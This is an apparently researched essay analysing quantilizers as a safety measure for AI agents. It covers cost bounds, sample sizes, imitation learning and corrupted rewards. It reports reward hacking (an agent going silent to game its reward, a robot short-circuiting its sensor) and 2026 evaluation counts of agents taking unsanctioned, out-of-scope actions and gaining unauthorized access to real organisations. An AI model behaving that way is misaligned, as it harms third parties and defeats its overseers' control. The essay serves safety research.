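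The comparison is less reassuring for harder tasks. If people succeed once in a million attempts, the comparison allows a million times C, and few operators would let people make a million attempts at something dangerous. The reply therefore covers limited tasks that people can already do reasonably often, though these may still be worth automating. Shah and colleagues themselves say, about a different safeguard, that restricting AI systems to well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources arguably gives up little of their value.

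### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept all of the mathematics. They part on four points of fact.

The base distribution matters most, because the bound is useless unless someone can find one with a low enough C and check that C is low. A learned base distribution adds a further doubt, because an agent that stays close to an approximation of a trusted policy may not stay close to the trusted policy, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out.

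The shape of the costs determines whether quantilizing is the right response. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's setting as one where actions can't be much better than expected but can be much worse. If losses have a known ceiling, maximizing or imitating may give a better guarantee. Actions that turn out much better than expected also complicate the calculation.

The proof covers one draw from a known distribution, so it may not apply when an agent performs long tasks or takes new actions. The bound may also not apply to a successor that the agent builds, because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, the agent has no special reason to make the successor a quantilizer.

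Defenders of the bound still need examples of tasks on which a quantilizer clearly outperforms imitation while C/q stays acceptably low. Shah and colleagues doubt that such an agent would be capable enough to be worth using.

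## Whether a safe base distribution can be found and checked

An operator can estimate how often a base distribution causes disasters by examining a sample of its plans. Suppose the operator examines n plans, drawn independently, and finds no disaster. If the true disaster rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any rate that would have given the clean record a chance below 5%. The highest rate left satisfies

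(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

On the server, 30,000 clean plans would show that the administrators destroy data in fewer than 1 plan in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises that limit to 1 in 100. If the operator wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the quantilizer, the base rate must be below 1 in a million, and the operator needs about 3 million clean plans to show that. In general, to limit the quantilizer's disaster rate to r, the operator needs about 3/(qr) clean base plans. A company that handles ten such requests a day would need eight years to collect 30,000 plans and more than 800 years to collect 3 million.

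Even these figures are optimistic. If the administrators destroy data once in 10,000 plans, a sample of 30,000 contains three disasters on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. An operator who finds three disasters can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,900. The figures also assume that the inspector recognises every disaster. If colleagues take months to notice that their measurements are gone, and the inspector therefore catches only half the cases, the upper limit on the disaster rate after finding none doubles.

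The operator could instead inspect the plans that the quantilizer selects. At q = 0.01, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 this way takes 30,000 inspections, a hundredth of the number needed for the base plans. But somebody has to judge these plans untried or run them and accept the damage, whereas the administrators' plans have already been tried. The operator must also repeat the inspections whenever the way of scoring plans changes. A check on the base distribution covers every utility function, so it takes fewer inspections in total after about 1/q changes.

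Both kinds of check depend on sampling under the conditions in which the agent will work. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents made no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 0.36%. But the agents could complete their tasks by permitted means, and the software around them blocked the prohibited tools, so on the paper's interpretation the record could not have shown a violation. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often agents would attempt unauthorized calls on tasks they cannot complete by permitted means.

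### Learned imitations of trusted people

Company records rarely contain a hundred different plans for the request at hand, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate the administrators and draw plans from it. C in the cost bound is then the average harm of the plans the model produces, so the administrators' safety record matters only as far as the model reproduces their behaviour.

Suppose the model puts 0.1% of its probability on behaviour that the administrators would never show. That behaviour can make up as much as 0.001/0.01 = 10% of the quantilizer's choices at q = 0.01, and all of them at q = 0.001. If all such behaviour destroys data, the base cost on the server is about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, and the bound at q = 0.01 rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

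Ordinary training does little to remove such a small error. It penalizes a model for giving low probability to actions people took. A model that moves 0.1% of its probability to actions people never take lowers the probability of each real action by only 0.1%, which raises its training loss by about 0.001 nats per decision (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

The model's errors matter most when people are predictable. If the administrators nearly always handle a request with the same plan, an accurate model might give that plan a probability of 0.97, and much of the remaining 0.03 could be the model's mistakes. If those mistakes score higher than the usual plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.03 might choose only mistakes.

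An operator can check the model's accuracy by sampling from it, though. If an inspector finds no inhuman plans among 3,000 samples, the operator can be about 95% confident that such plans have a total probability below 0.1% under the model. This check works for situations that the operator can set up in advance. In a new situation, the model has to extrapolate from its training, and its errors may be much larger.

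### Why a careful imitator allows for strange behaviour

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that even an ideal imitator has this problem. They study agents that maximize a flawed reward while a limit on KL divergence keeps them close to an imitation of a trusted policy. They show that an agent and the trusted policy can both be close to the imitation while the agent's KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. This happens if the agent sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes but that has a small probability under the imitation. The probability ratio between the agent and the trusted policy is then also infinite, so a quantilizer has the same problem.

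Their ideal imitator is Bayesian. It weights every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people choose their actions by the hypothesis's simplicity and by how well it has predicted those actions so far. A hypothesis's initial weight halves with each extra bit in the program that expresses it. To predict the next action, the imitator takes the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

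Suppose one hypothesis describes the administrators' habits correctly. In a variant of it, they follow the same habits until the server's clock first reaches the year 2040, and then delete everything. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until 2040, so no earlier record can change their relative weights. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the variant still has about a millionth of the original's weight when 2040 comes. Every other hypothesis has a similar variant, so the imitator must then assign a probability of at least about one in a million to deleting everything.

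More data helps only when simple events happen for the first time, leaving more complex ones as the events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because the clock reaching a new time is itself an event, and there is always some very large number with a short description that the clock has yet to reach.

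Their main result, Theorem 1, is that once such an event has occurred, for any level of utility below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds it and whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than the sum of four program lengths. The first program computes the utility function, the second detects the event, and the third computes a number that determines when the search for a good policy stops. The fourth length is a small constant for general machinery. The sum doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting afterwards, or on how safely the trusted people would have behaved.

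A utility function that adds up rewards can be written as a very short program, so an agent with a moderate KL allowance can seize control of the reward signal if that is the only way to get nearly maximal reward. The agent can wait for a suitable event, because imitating people in the meantime uses none of its KL allowance.

The theorem is a limited guide to real systems. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say the third program length is harder to interpret than the others. They defend the idealization as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and suggest that machine-learning systems may have the same problem as they become more careful.

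### From a KL limit to a quantilizer

KL divergence is an average, but the proof of Theorem 1 gives a stronger bound that holds for every sequence of actions. Let Δ be the sum of the four lengths. The imitator assigns each sequence at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy assigns it, so the ratio of the reward-seeking policy's probability to the imitator's never exceeds 2^Δ.

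This step also applies to a quantilizer that chooses a whole plan at once after the event. If q is 2^(−Δ) or smaller, the reward-seeking policy stays within the quantilizer's cap on every plan. No agent within that cap has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer, so the quantilizer's is nearly maximal too. If nearly maximal utility requires harmful behaviour, the quantilizer will behave harmfully, even if the people it imitates never would.

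The conclusion doesn't carry over to larger values of q. Suppose the imitator gives some strange behaviour a probability of exactly 2⁻²⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that by a factor of 100 at most, to about 1 in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Another agent limited only to a KL divergence of 6.6 bits could show the strange behaviour in about 38% of its runs, because KL divergence limits only the average log probability ratio. A quantilizer with a moderate q is therefore much less exposed to this error. But 2^(−Δ) is only the minimum probability that the ideal imitator must give such behaviour, and a real model may give it far more.

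Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's. A second model rewarded the agent on a scale from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent started from the same Mixtral model and had a KL allowance for the whole conversation of 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others.

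With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. By then silence was the established pattern, and continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less successfully. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and judged the unmodified model the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% with the 10-nat agent.

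Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the allowance didn't make the agent behave more normally. The agent gave empty replies about as often as before with an allowance of 10 nats, and more often with 20. An allowance that looks strict when averaged over every token can therefore be enough for a permanent change at the start.

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the model can reliably do something to which the model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 of the training conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model. They didn't count such conversations, so this inference rests on what they find plausible. They also acknowledge that they didn't test their theory's claim that the harmful behaviour is simple because it is optimal, since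 silence is simple for other reasons.

The experiment involved much stronger selection than most proposals for quantilizers. A quantilizer would need a q of about 1 in 22,000 to use 10 nats, and about 1 in 485 million to use 20. At q = 0.01, it can use at most 4.6 nats. If the unmodified model falls into lasting silence in fewer than 1 in 22,000 conversations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in fewer than 1 in 220. The experiment is good evidence that strong selection finds simple, inhuman patterns in a language model, but weaker evidence that mild selection does.

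### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base distribution, an imitator from the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns, rather than an average across hypotheses. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help.

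Suppose the imitator on the server has two equally credible hypotheses about the administrators.

| Plan | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Compress archives | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delete the measurements | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If deleting the measurements scores best, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will delete them every time when its base distribution is the average, but never when it is the minimum, because one credible hypothesis gives that plan zero probability.

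The guarantee requires that a correct description of the people is among the hypotheses that the imitator takes seriously. The minimum m(a) then can't exceed h(a), the probability that the people themselves would take action a. For a quantilizer that uses the minimum as its base distribution,

Q(a) ≤ m(a)/q ≤ h(a)/q,

so the cost bound holds relative to the people, with no extra term for the model's errors. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a KL limit. If the minimum probabilities add up to less than q, the agent can't fill its top fraction, and it has to ask for help with the remaining probability.

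The setting α determines how far down the ranking a hypothesis can fall before the imitator drops it. A lower α keeps more hypotheses, any of which can block an action. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the correct hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops that hypothesis. Programmers don't know which hypothesis is correct, so they have to estimate its weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the estimate.

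Requests for help eventually become rare. If we cube the probability of a request at each step and add up the results over all time, the total is finite. The probability can still decline slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The main obstacle is that nobody had a practical way to build this imitator when Cohen and colleagues wrote, so they couldn't test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might replace the list of hypotheses. But they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The group would not block a mistake that all its models make.

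### Drawing rarer characters from a language model

Many designers would take a simpler route and prompt an existing language model. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish a task and is about to describe how. The model's continuations serve as the base distribution. The post's author expects such a system at q = 1 to be about as safe as a person and no more powerful. The designer could ask for an "extremely capable" person instead, but a more capable person can also do more damage.

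Lowering q has a similar effect without any change to the prompt. If the task is a problem in biology, the top-scoring continuations may come from a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or from an ordinary one on the best day of their career. They may also come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, since a model trained on human writing can imitate that character too. The post's author therefore considers a small q dangerous both because the agent draws on more powerful people and because it becomes more likely to draw on something that isn't human.

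The cost bound already allows for both, provided that C includes the harm these characters do. But an operator who reads a few hundred typical continuations probably won't come across them. After 300 clean samples, by the rule of three, a dangerous character could still have a probability of 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could draw on that character every time. An operator needs more than 3/q clean samples before the check rules out anything.

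The post's author concludes that quantilizing adds little to a language model, because every gain in power weakens the guarantee and is small for the computation it takes. At q = 0.01 the agent gets 6.6 bits of selection for about a hundred times the computation, which might be better used to run a larger model. One reader replied in the comments that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough, not to make language models safer. The reader also considered the statistical tradeoff fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the training distribution isn't safe. The reader's judgment seems right for moderate q, where the factor of 1/q is known but the harm in the model's distribution isn't.

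Another reader suggested feeding the model's own outputs back into its training, so that its base distribution for biology work gradually improves. If each round keeps only the better half of the outputs, it at most doubles the probability of any output, but these increases multiply. After ten rounds, some outputs may be 1,024 times as likely as they were at the start, so the operator would have to check the new distribution from scratch.

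Prompting a language model is itself a form of selection. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) described language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt with probability z can make a text up to 1/z times as likely, so z corresponds to q. For a long and unusual prompt, z is so small that the safety of human writing in general guarantees almost nothing about the model's output. The operator can avoid this problem by estimating C from the prompted model's own outputs, but has to repeat the estimate for each new prompt.

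### Measured rates for agents in 2026

A designer could also run a current AI agent many times on a task and choose among the best-scoring runs. The agent's ordinary behaviour would then be the base distribution, and several counts from 2026 indicate how safe that behaviour is.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. If each such run has a cost of 1 and the others 0, C is about 0.082. The bound C/q is then 0.82 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.082 it reaches 1, the highest possible cost, and so guarantees nothing. With best-of-N sampling, the bound guarantees nothing once N reaches 13.

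The rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had such an incident in one of its 35 runs (about 3%), and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had one in nine of its 43 (about 21%). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which by the rule of three is consistent with any rate up to about 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents reused material that earlier ones had left behind, so formulas for independent draws are only a rough guide.

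The test conditions differed from those of deployment. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the 8.2% is an estimate of C only for those agents on that task.

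Later work at the institute shows how much the rate depends on the model and the instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from simulated challenges, again run without the classifiers. GPT-6 Astra took the most severe kind of unsanctioned action in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of scope, the researchers then added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An operator who measured C with that line in the prompt and later deleted the line would be relying on a figure about six times too low.

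The rate of unsafe actions also depends on the kind of task. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases that had a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 26.8–40.0% of cases that had none. All 20 models tested did worse when there was no safe way. An average over both kinds of case is valid only while the mix stays the same. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks can be done safely, and it acts unsafely in 6% of those and 35% of the rest. Its overall rate is about 7.5%, so the bound at q = 0.5 is 15%. If a new customer brings only tasks that can't be done safely, the bound rises to 70%.

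Other counts are far lower. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about 1 run in 47,000, which would give a bound of 0.2% at q = 0.01. But the models could reach the internet only because an environment that should have been sealed was misconfigured. If they could have reached it in only 1,000 of the runs, the rate among those runs would be 3 in 1,000, and the bound at q = 0.01 would be 30%.

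| Count | Rate | q at which the bound becomes empty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review, reported by Help Net Security | 0.002% | 0.00002 |
| *AURA-Eval*, frontier models, safe route available | 5.4–7.4% | 0.054–0.074 |
| AISI, all models | 8.2% | 0.082 |
| *AURA-Eval*, frontier models, no safe route | 26.8–40.0% | 0.268–0.400 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 0.29 |

These studies count different things, so the rows can't be used to rank the agents by safety. But the results show that a current agent can be an unusable base distribution for one task and a fairly good one for another.

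A designer can reduce C by screening the agent's runs before the quantilizer chooses among them. If 8.2% of runs were unsanctioned and a filter stopped 99% of those, about 0.09% of the remaining runs would be unsanctioned, and the bound at q = 0.01 would be about 9%. The bound applies to the screened distribution even if some runs score well because they got past the filter. But the operator has to measure the filter's success rate on the same kind of task, and supporting a claim of 99% requires a large sample of unsanctioned runs.

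Changes to an agent's surroundings also change its base distribution. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and revising the design of its tests. The same agents may now behave differently on the same challenge, and a new estimate of C would require new runs.

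## Whether rare harms and offsetting benefits defeat the bound

Suppose the operator has a reliable figure for C. A rare catastrophe does not invalidate the cost bound, which holds for any hidden cost that is never negative and has a finite average under the base distribution, even if all of the cost comes from one plan in 10,000. Hidden benefits are a more serious problem, because large benefits can cancel out large harms and leave the average cost low.

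### Where the harm lies

The way harm is distributed across plans affects only how close the quantilizer's actual cost comes to the bound. If the plans that the quantilizer keeps account for a share s of the base cost, its expected hidden cost is exactly

E_Q[c] = sC/q.

This equals the bound only when s is 1. The table shows five ways to distribute the same base cost of 0.0001 over the server's 10,000 equally likely plans. In each case q is 0.1, so the quantilizer keeps 1,000 plans and the bound is 0.001.

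| Where the hidden cost lies | Share s in the plans kept | Quantilizer's expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan costs 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 plans cost 0.01 each, and the quantilizer keeps half of them | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Each of the 1,000 kept plans costs 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| One kept plan costs 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| One discarded plan costs 1 | 0 | 0 |

If every plan does the same harm, the quantilizer's expected cost is no higher than that of imitation. If all the harm lies in the top tenth of plans, the expected cost rises by a factor of 10, whether the harm is a thousand small losses or one destroyed data set. An operator may still care which it is, because a single rare disaster is much harder to find in a sample of plans than many small losses.

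Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how often very large costs occur. Suppose the most harmful plans always score best, which is the worst possible ranking. If costs follow an exponential distribution, where large values quickly become rare, the most harmful 1% of plans account for 5.6% of the harm, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of 5.6C. If costs follow a power law, where the share of plans costing more than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, the most harmful fraction q accounts for a share q^(1−1/α) of the harm. At q = 0.01, the expected cost is then 10C for α = 2 and 66C for α = 1.1.

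The gap widens as q falls. At q = 0.0001, the exponential case gives an expected cost of about 10C, and the power law with α = 1.1 gives about 4,300C. Both are below the bound of 10,000C. If α is 1 or less, the average cost is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Tails matter even more for an agent that optimizes without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. A quantilizer's operator can apply the cost bound without knowing the tail's shape, but an operator who knows the tail is thin can safely use a smaller q than the bound alone justifies.

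### Harm from ordinary shortcuts

The factor of 1/q applies to everyday side effects as well as to disasters. Suppose 1% of the administrators' plans clear a shared cache without warning, and other teams lose an hour of work each time. The base cost is 0.01 hours per request. Clearing the cache is quick, so if the utility function rewards speed, these plans may score best. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then clear the cache every time, so the expected cost would be one hour per request, 100 times the base cost.

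At ten requests a day, colleagues lose an hour every ten days because of the administrators and ten hours every day because of the quantilizer. The agent never does anything that an administrator wouldn't do, but it constantly takes a shortcut that they take only occasionally. Colleagues may have put up with the shortcut only because it was uncommon.

A shortcut that people already take half the time can at most double in frequency, while one that they take 1% of the time can become 100 times as frequent. The largest increases are possible for actions that people rarely take but that score highly on the utility function.

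The operator can at least see routine harm. A few hundred of the administrators' plans would probably include some that clear the cache, so the operator could estimate the harm and choose a larger q, or remove those plans from the base distribution. After deployment, people would complain within days. The bound is less reassuring about small harms that nobody traces to the agent, such as a slight slowdown in other teams' programs. These can also grow by a factor of 100, and the operator might never connect them with the choice of q.

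### When the hidden effects can be good

The proof of the cost bound works only if hidden cost is never negative, and a plan with a hidden benefit has a negative hidden cost. Carey studies what happens when the operator allows for such plans, in a setting he calls a robust reward problem. The designer writes down an explicit reward U, and the agent's true performance is U + I, where I is the implicit reward the designer left out. The agent doesn't know I, but it has a distribution of human demonstrations as its base distribution.

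The demonstrations are k-adequate if the average of I under them is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher must show in the demonstrations whatever the instructions leave out. The strategy with the best guaranteed performance then depends on the limits the operator can place on I.

First suppose that I never exceeds some ceiling b. Then b − I is never negative, and its average under the demonstrations is at most b + k. The ordinary cost bound limits its average under the quantilizer to (b + k)/q, and rearranging gives

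E_Q[I] ≥ −k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With b = 0, this is the original bound. Carey proves that the quantilizer still has the best guarantee for any other b, but the guarantee weakens quickly as b rises. On the server, with k = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, the largest possible expected loss is 0.001 if there are no hidden benefits, and 0.091 if a plan can have hidden benefits worth up to 0.01.

To reach that limit, an adversary gives each discarded plan a benefit of 0.01 and each kept plan a loss of 0.091. The discarded plans' benefits offset most of the kept plans' losses, so the average over all the plans is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.091 = −0.0001, as the operator believes.

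Now suppose instead that I can never fall below −L, but has no ceiling. An adversary can give every plan that the quantilizer keeps the full loss of L, and hide it in the average with a huge benefit on some plan that the quantilizer drops. The demonstrations then provide no protection, and the quantilizer can guarantee only its expected explicit reward minus L. A maximizer can also lose L at most, and its explicit reward is at least as high, so its guarantee is at least as good. An imitator guarantees the average explicit reward of the demonstrations minus k. Carey's proof shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. (His theorem, as printed, sets both figures as limits at once, which is too strong, because each of the two strategies achieves its own guarantee.)

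If the cost I is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often, so an adversary can assign an enormous loss to the first and a matching benefit to the second. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans that the quantilizer keeps does a million units of harm, and one of the 9,000 that it drops does a million units of good. The two cancel in the base average, but the quantilizer's expected loss is 1,000 units per run. Increasing the harm and the benefit together can make that loss arbitrarily large.

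The table applies these results to the earlier example in which plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here k is 0.005 and q is 0.1.

| Limit on the implicit reward | Imitation's guarantee | Quantilizer's guarantee | Maximizer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0.495 | 0.90 | None |
| Never above 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.81 | None |
| Never below −0.2 | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Never below −1 | 0.495 | −0.05 | 0 |
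| No limit | 0.495 | None | None |

The best q also depends on b, the ceiling on hidden benefits. In this example, the quantilizer's guarantee is 1 − q/2 − (k + b)/q + b, which is highest at q = √(2(k + b)). That gives q = 0.1 for b = 0 and about 0.46 for b = 0.1. Once b reaches 0.495, the best setting is q = 1, which is imitation. The case for selecting high scorers therefore weakens gradually as b increases.

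A limit on losses doesn't by itself make the quantilizer's guarantee lower than the maximizer's. If the operator knows that I never exceeds 0 and never falls below −0.2, the quantilizer still guarantees 0.90 and the maximizer 0.80. The quantilizer guarantees less than the maximizer only when the operator can't rule out hidden benefits.

### Butterfly effects

The offsetting benefits on the server could be ordinary. Suppose that in 90% of their plans the administrators talk to the other teams before deleting anything, and these conversations turn up small problems worth fixing, a hidden benefit of 1. In the other 10% they delete files without asking and do harm worth 9. The average hidden effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so an auditor who looks only at the overall effect would report that ordinary plans do no harm on average. But deleting without asking is faster, and if speed raises the score,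 a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps exactly the plans that skip the conversation, so every run does harm worth 9.

The theorem applies to this example if the operator defines hidden cost so that each beneficial plan has a cost of zero instead of a negative cost. C is then 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the bound of C/q = 9 is correct. An operator can always satisfy the theorem's condition this way, but has to measure the harms separately from the benefits that offset them, so a good overall record is not enough.

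Taylor raised an extreme version of this problem, which she attributed to butterfly effects, in which small choices can have large and remote consequences. An administrator who sends an email at 10:02 instead of 10:05 might change who attends a meeting, what the company decides there, and much that follows. If most ordinary actions are very good or very bad for this reason, the harms in the base distribution are enormous, and ordinary behaviour is acceptable only because equally large benefits offset them. A quantilizer may keep most of the harm and lose the benefit. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

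Suppose half of the server plans eventually lead to good worth 100 and the other half to harm worth 100. Imitation has an average effect of zero. Counting only the harms, C is 50, and the bound at q = 0.1 is 500. That is useless, since no plan does more than 100 units of harm. What the quantilizer actually does depends on how the scores relate to the remote effects:

| Harmful share of the plans kept | Quantilizer's average effect |
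|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | −10 |
| 100% | −100 |

If the agent can't predict the remote effects, its scores probably have little to do with them. About half of the plans it keeps should then be good and half bad, as with the administrators' own plans. Butterfly effects make the guarantee vacuous in this case, but they give no reason to expect bad results.

The danger grows with the agent's ability to predict remote consequences. An agent that predicted them well would rank plans by all their effects on free disk space, however indirect. Cancelling a large research project would free a great deal of space, while helping it succeed would fill the disk. Because the utility function omits the value of the research, the agent would systematically keep plans that harm the project and discard those that help it. Taylor left open how much this problem matters in practice.

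One partial remedy is to apply the bound to a single kind of harm. The number of data sets that a plan destroys can't be negative, so benefits elsewhere can't offset it. If the administrators destroy an average of 0.0001 data sets per plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 destroys at most 0.001 on average, whatever other effects its plans have. MIRI describes a related idea from Taylor's paper, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designer specifies a domain where the agent must have low impact and allows larger effects elsewhere. But the operator then has to name the harms that count, and part of the bound's appeal was that it covers harms nobody thought to list.

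The original assumption of no hidden benefits is reasonable when the designer has put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, and when ordinary ways of doing the task seldom bring large unintended benefits. Freeing disk space comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. For an agent that runs a company or directs a research programme, large unplanned benefits and harms are both likely, so Carey's last case, where only imitation has a guarantee, is the better model.

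### Agents with corrupted rewards

An operator can also prevent benefits from concealing harms by counting the misleading options instead of taking an average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) does this for agents that learn from a reward signal. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The paper calls a state of the world corrupt if the reward the agent observes there differs from the true reward.

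An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the environment. Without some assumption about the errors in observed rewards, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any environment has a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, so whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

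Everitt and colleagues then assume that at most m of the n states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for every threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more, so at least a tenth have a true reward of at least 0.9. Even so, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have nearly the worst possible regret, because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. Without information about which states are corrupt, it settles on the state whose observed reward seems most promising, and that state may be corrupt.

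Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)n states qualify, and at most m of them are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)n). Otherwise the agent's true reward is at least δ. Its average regret per step is therefore at most

1 − δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

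With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its regret is at most about 0.06. These limits hold even if all of the harm lies in the single state with the highest reading, which is the kind of concentration that supposedly breaks the cost bound.

The result closely matches the cost bound with a uniform base distribution over states. A corrupt state can overstate the reward by at most 1, so the base cost C is at most 0.001. The threshold keeps about 3.2% of the states, so q is about 0.032 and the bound C/q is also about 0.032. The agent loses about another 0.032 by accepting states that score slightly below the maximum, for a total loss of about 0.06. Some corrupt states may have a true reward above the observed one, but they can't mask the states that overstate it here,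 because the assumption limits the number of corrupt states and not their average error.

Random choice alone doesn't protect an agent from corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. The sound state has an observed and true reward of just under 1, and the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One action leads to the sound state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. A soft-max agent gives every action some probability, with more for actions of higher estimated value. With 100 actions, 99 lead to the corrupt state and look slightly better, so the agent spends nearly all its time there, however random its choices are. The quantilizing agent picks between the two states with equal probability and gets about half the possible true reward.

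The difference comes from what the agents randomize over. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the 100 actions would fail just as the soft-max agent does, because 99 of those actions are harmful. The cost bound would still hold, but it would guarantee nothing because C would be near 1.

The same difficulty arises when an agent can't stay in one place and has to choose among policies (ways of acting). Many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent that finds policies drawing their rewards from separate sets of states, then chooses among them at random, favouring those that draw on more states. They say this agent needs too much data, memory and computation for practical use. Its guarantee also weakens when the agent must spend much of its time travelling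 between rewarding states.

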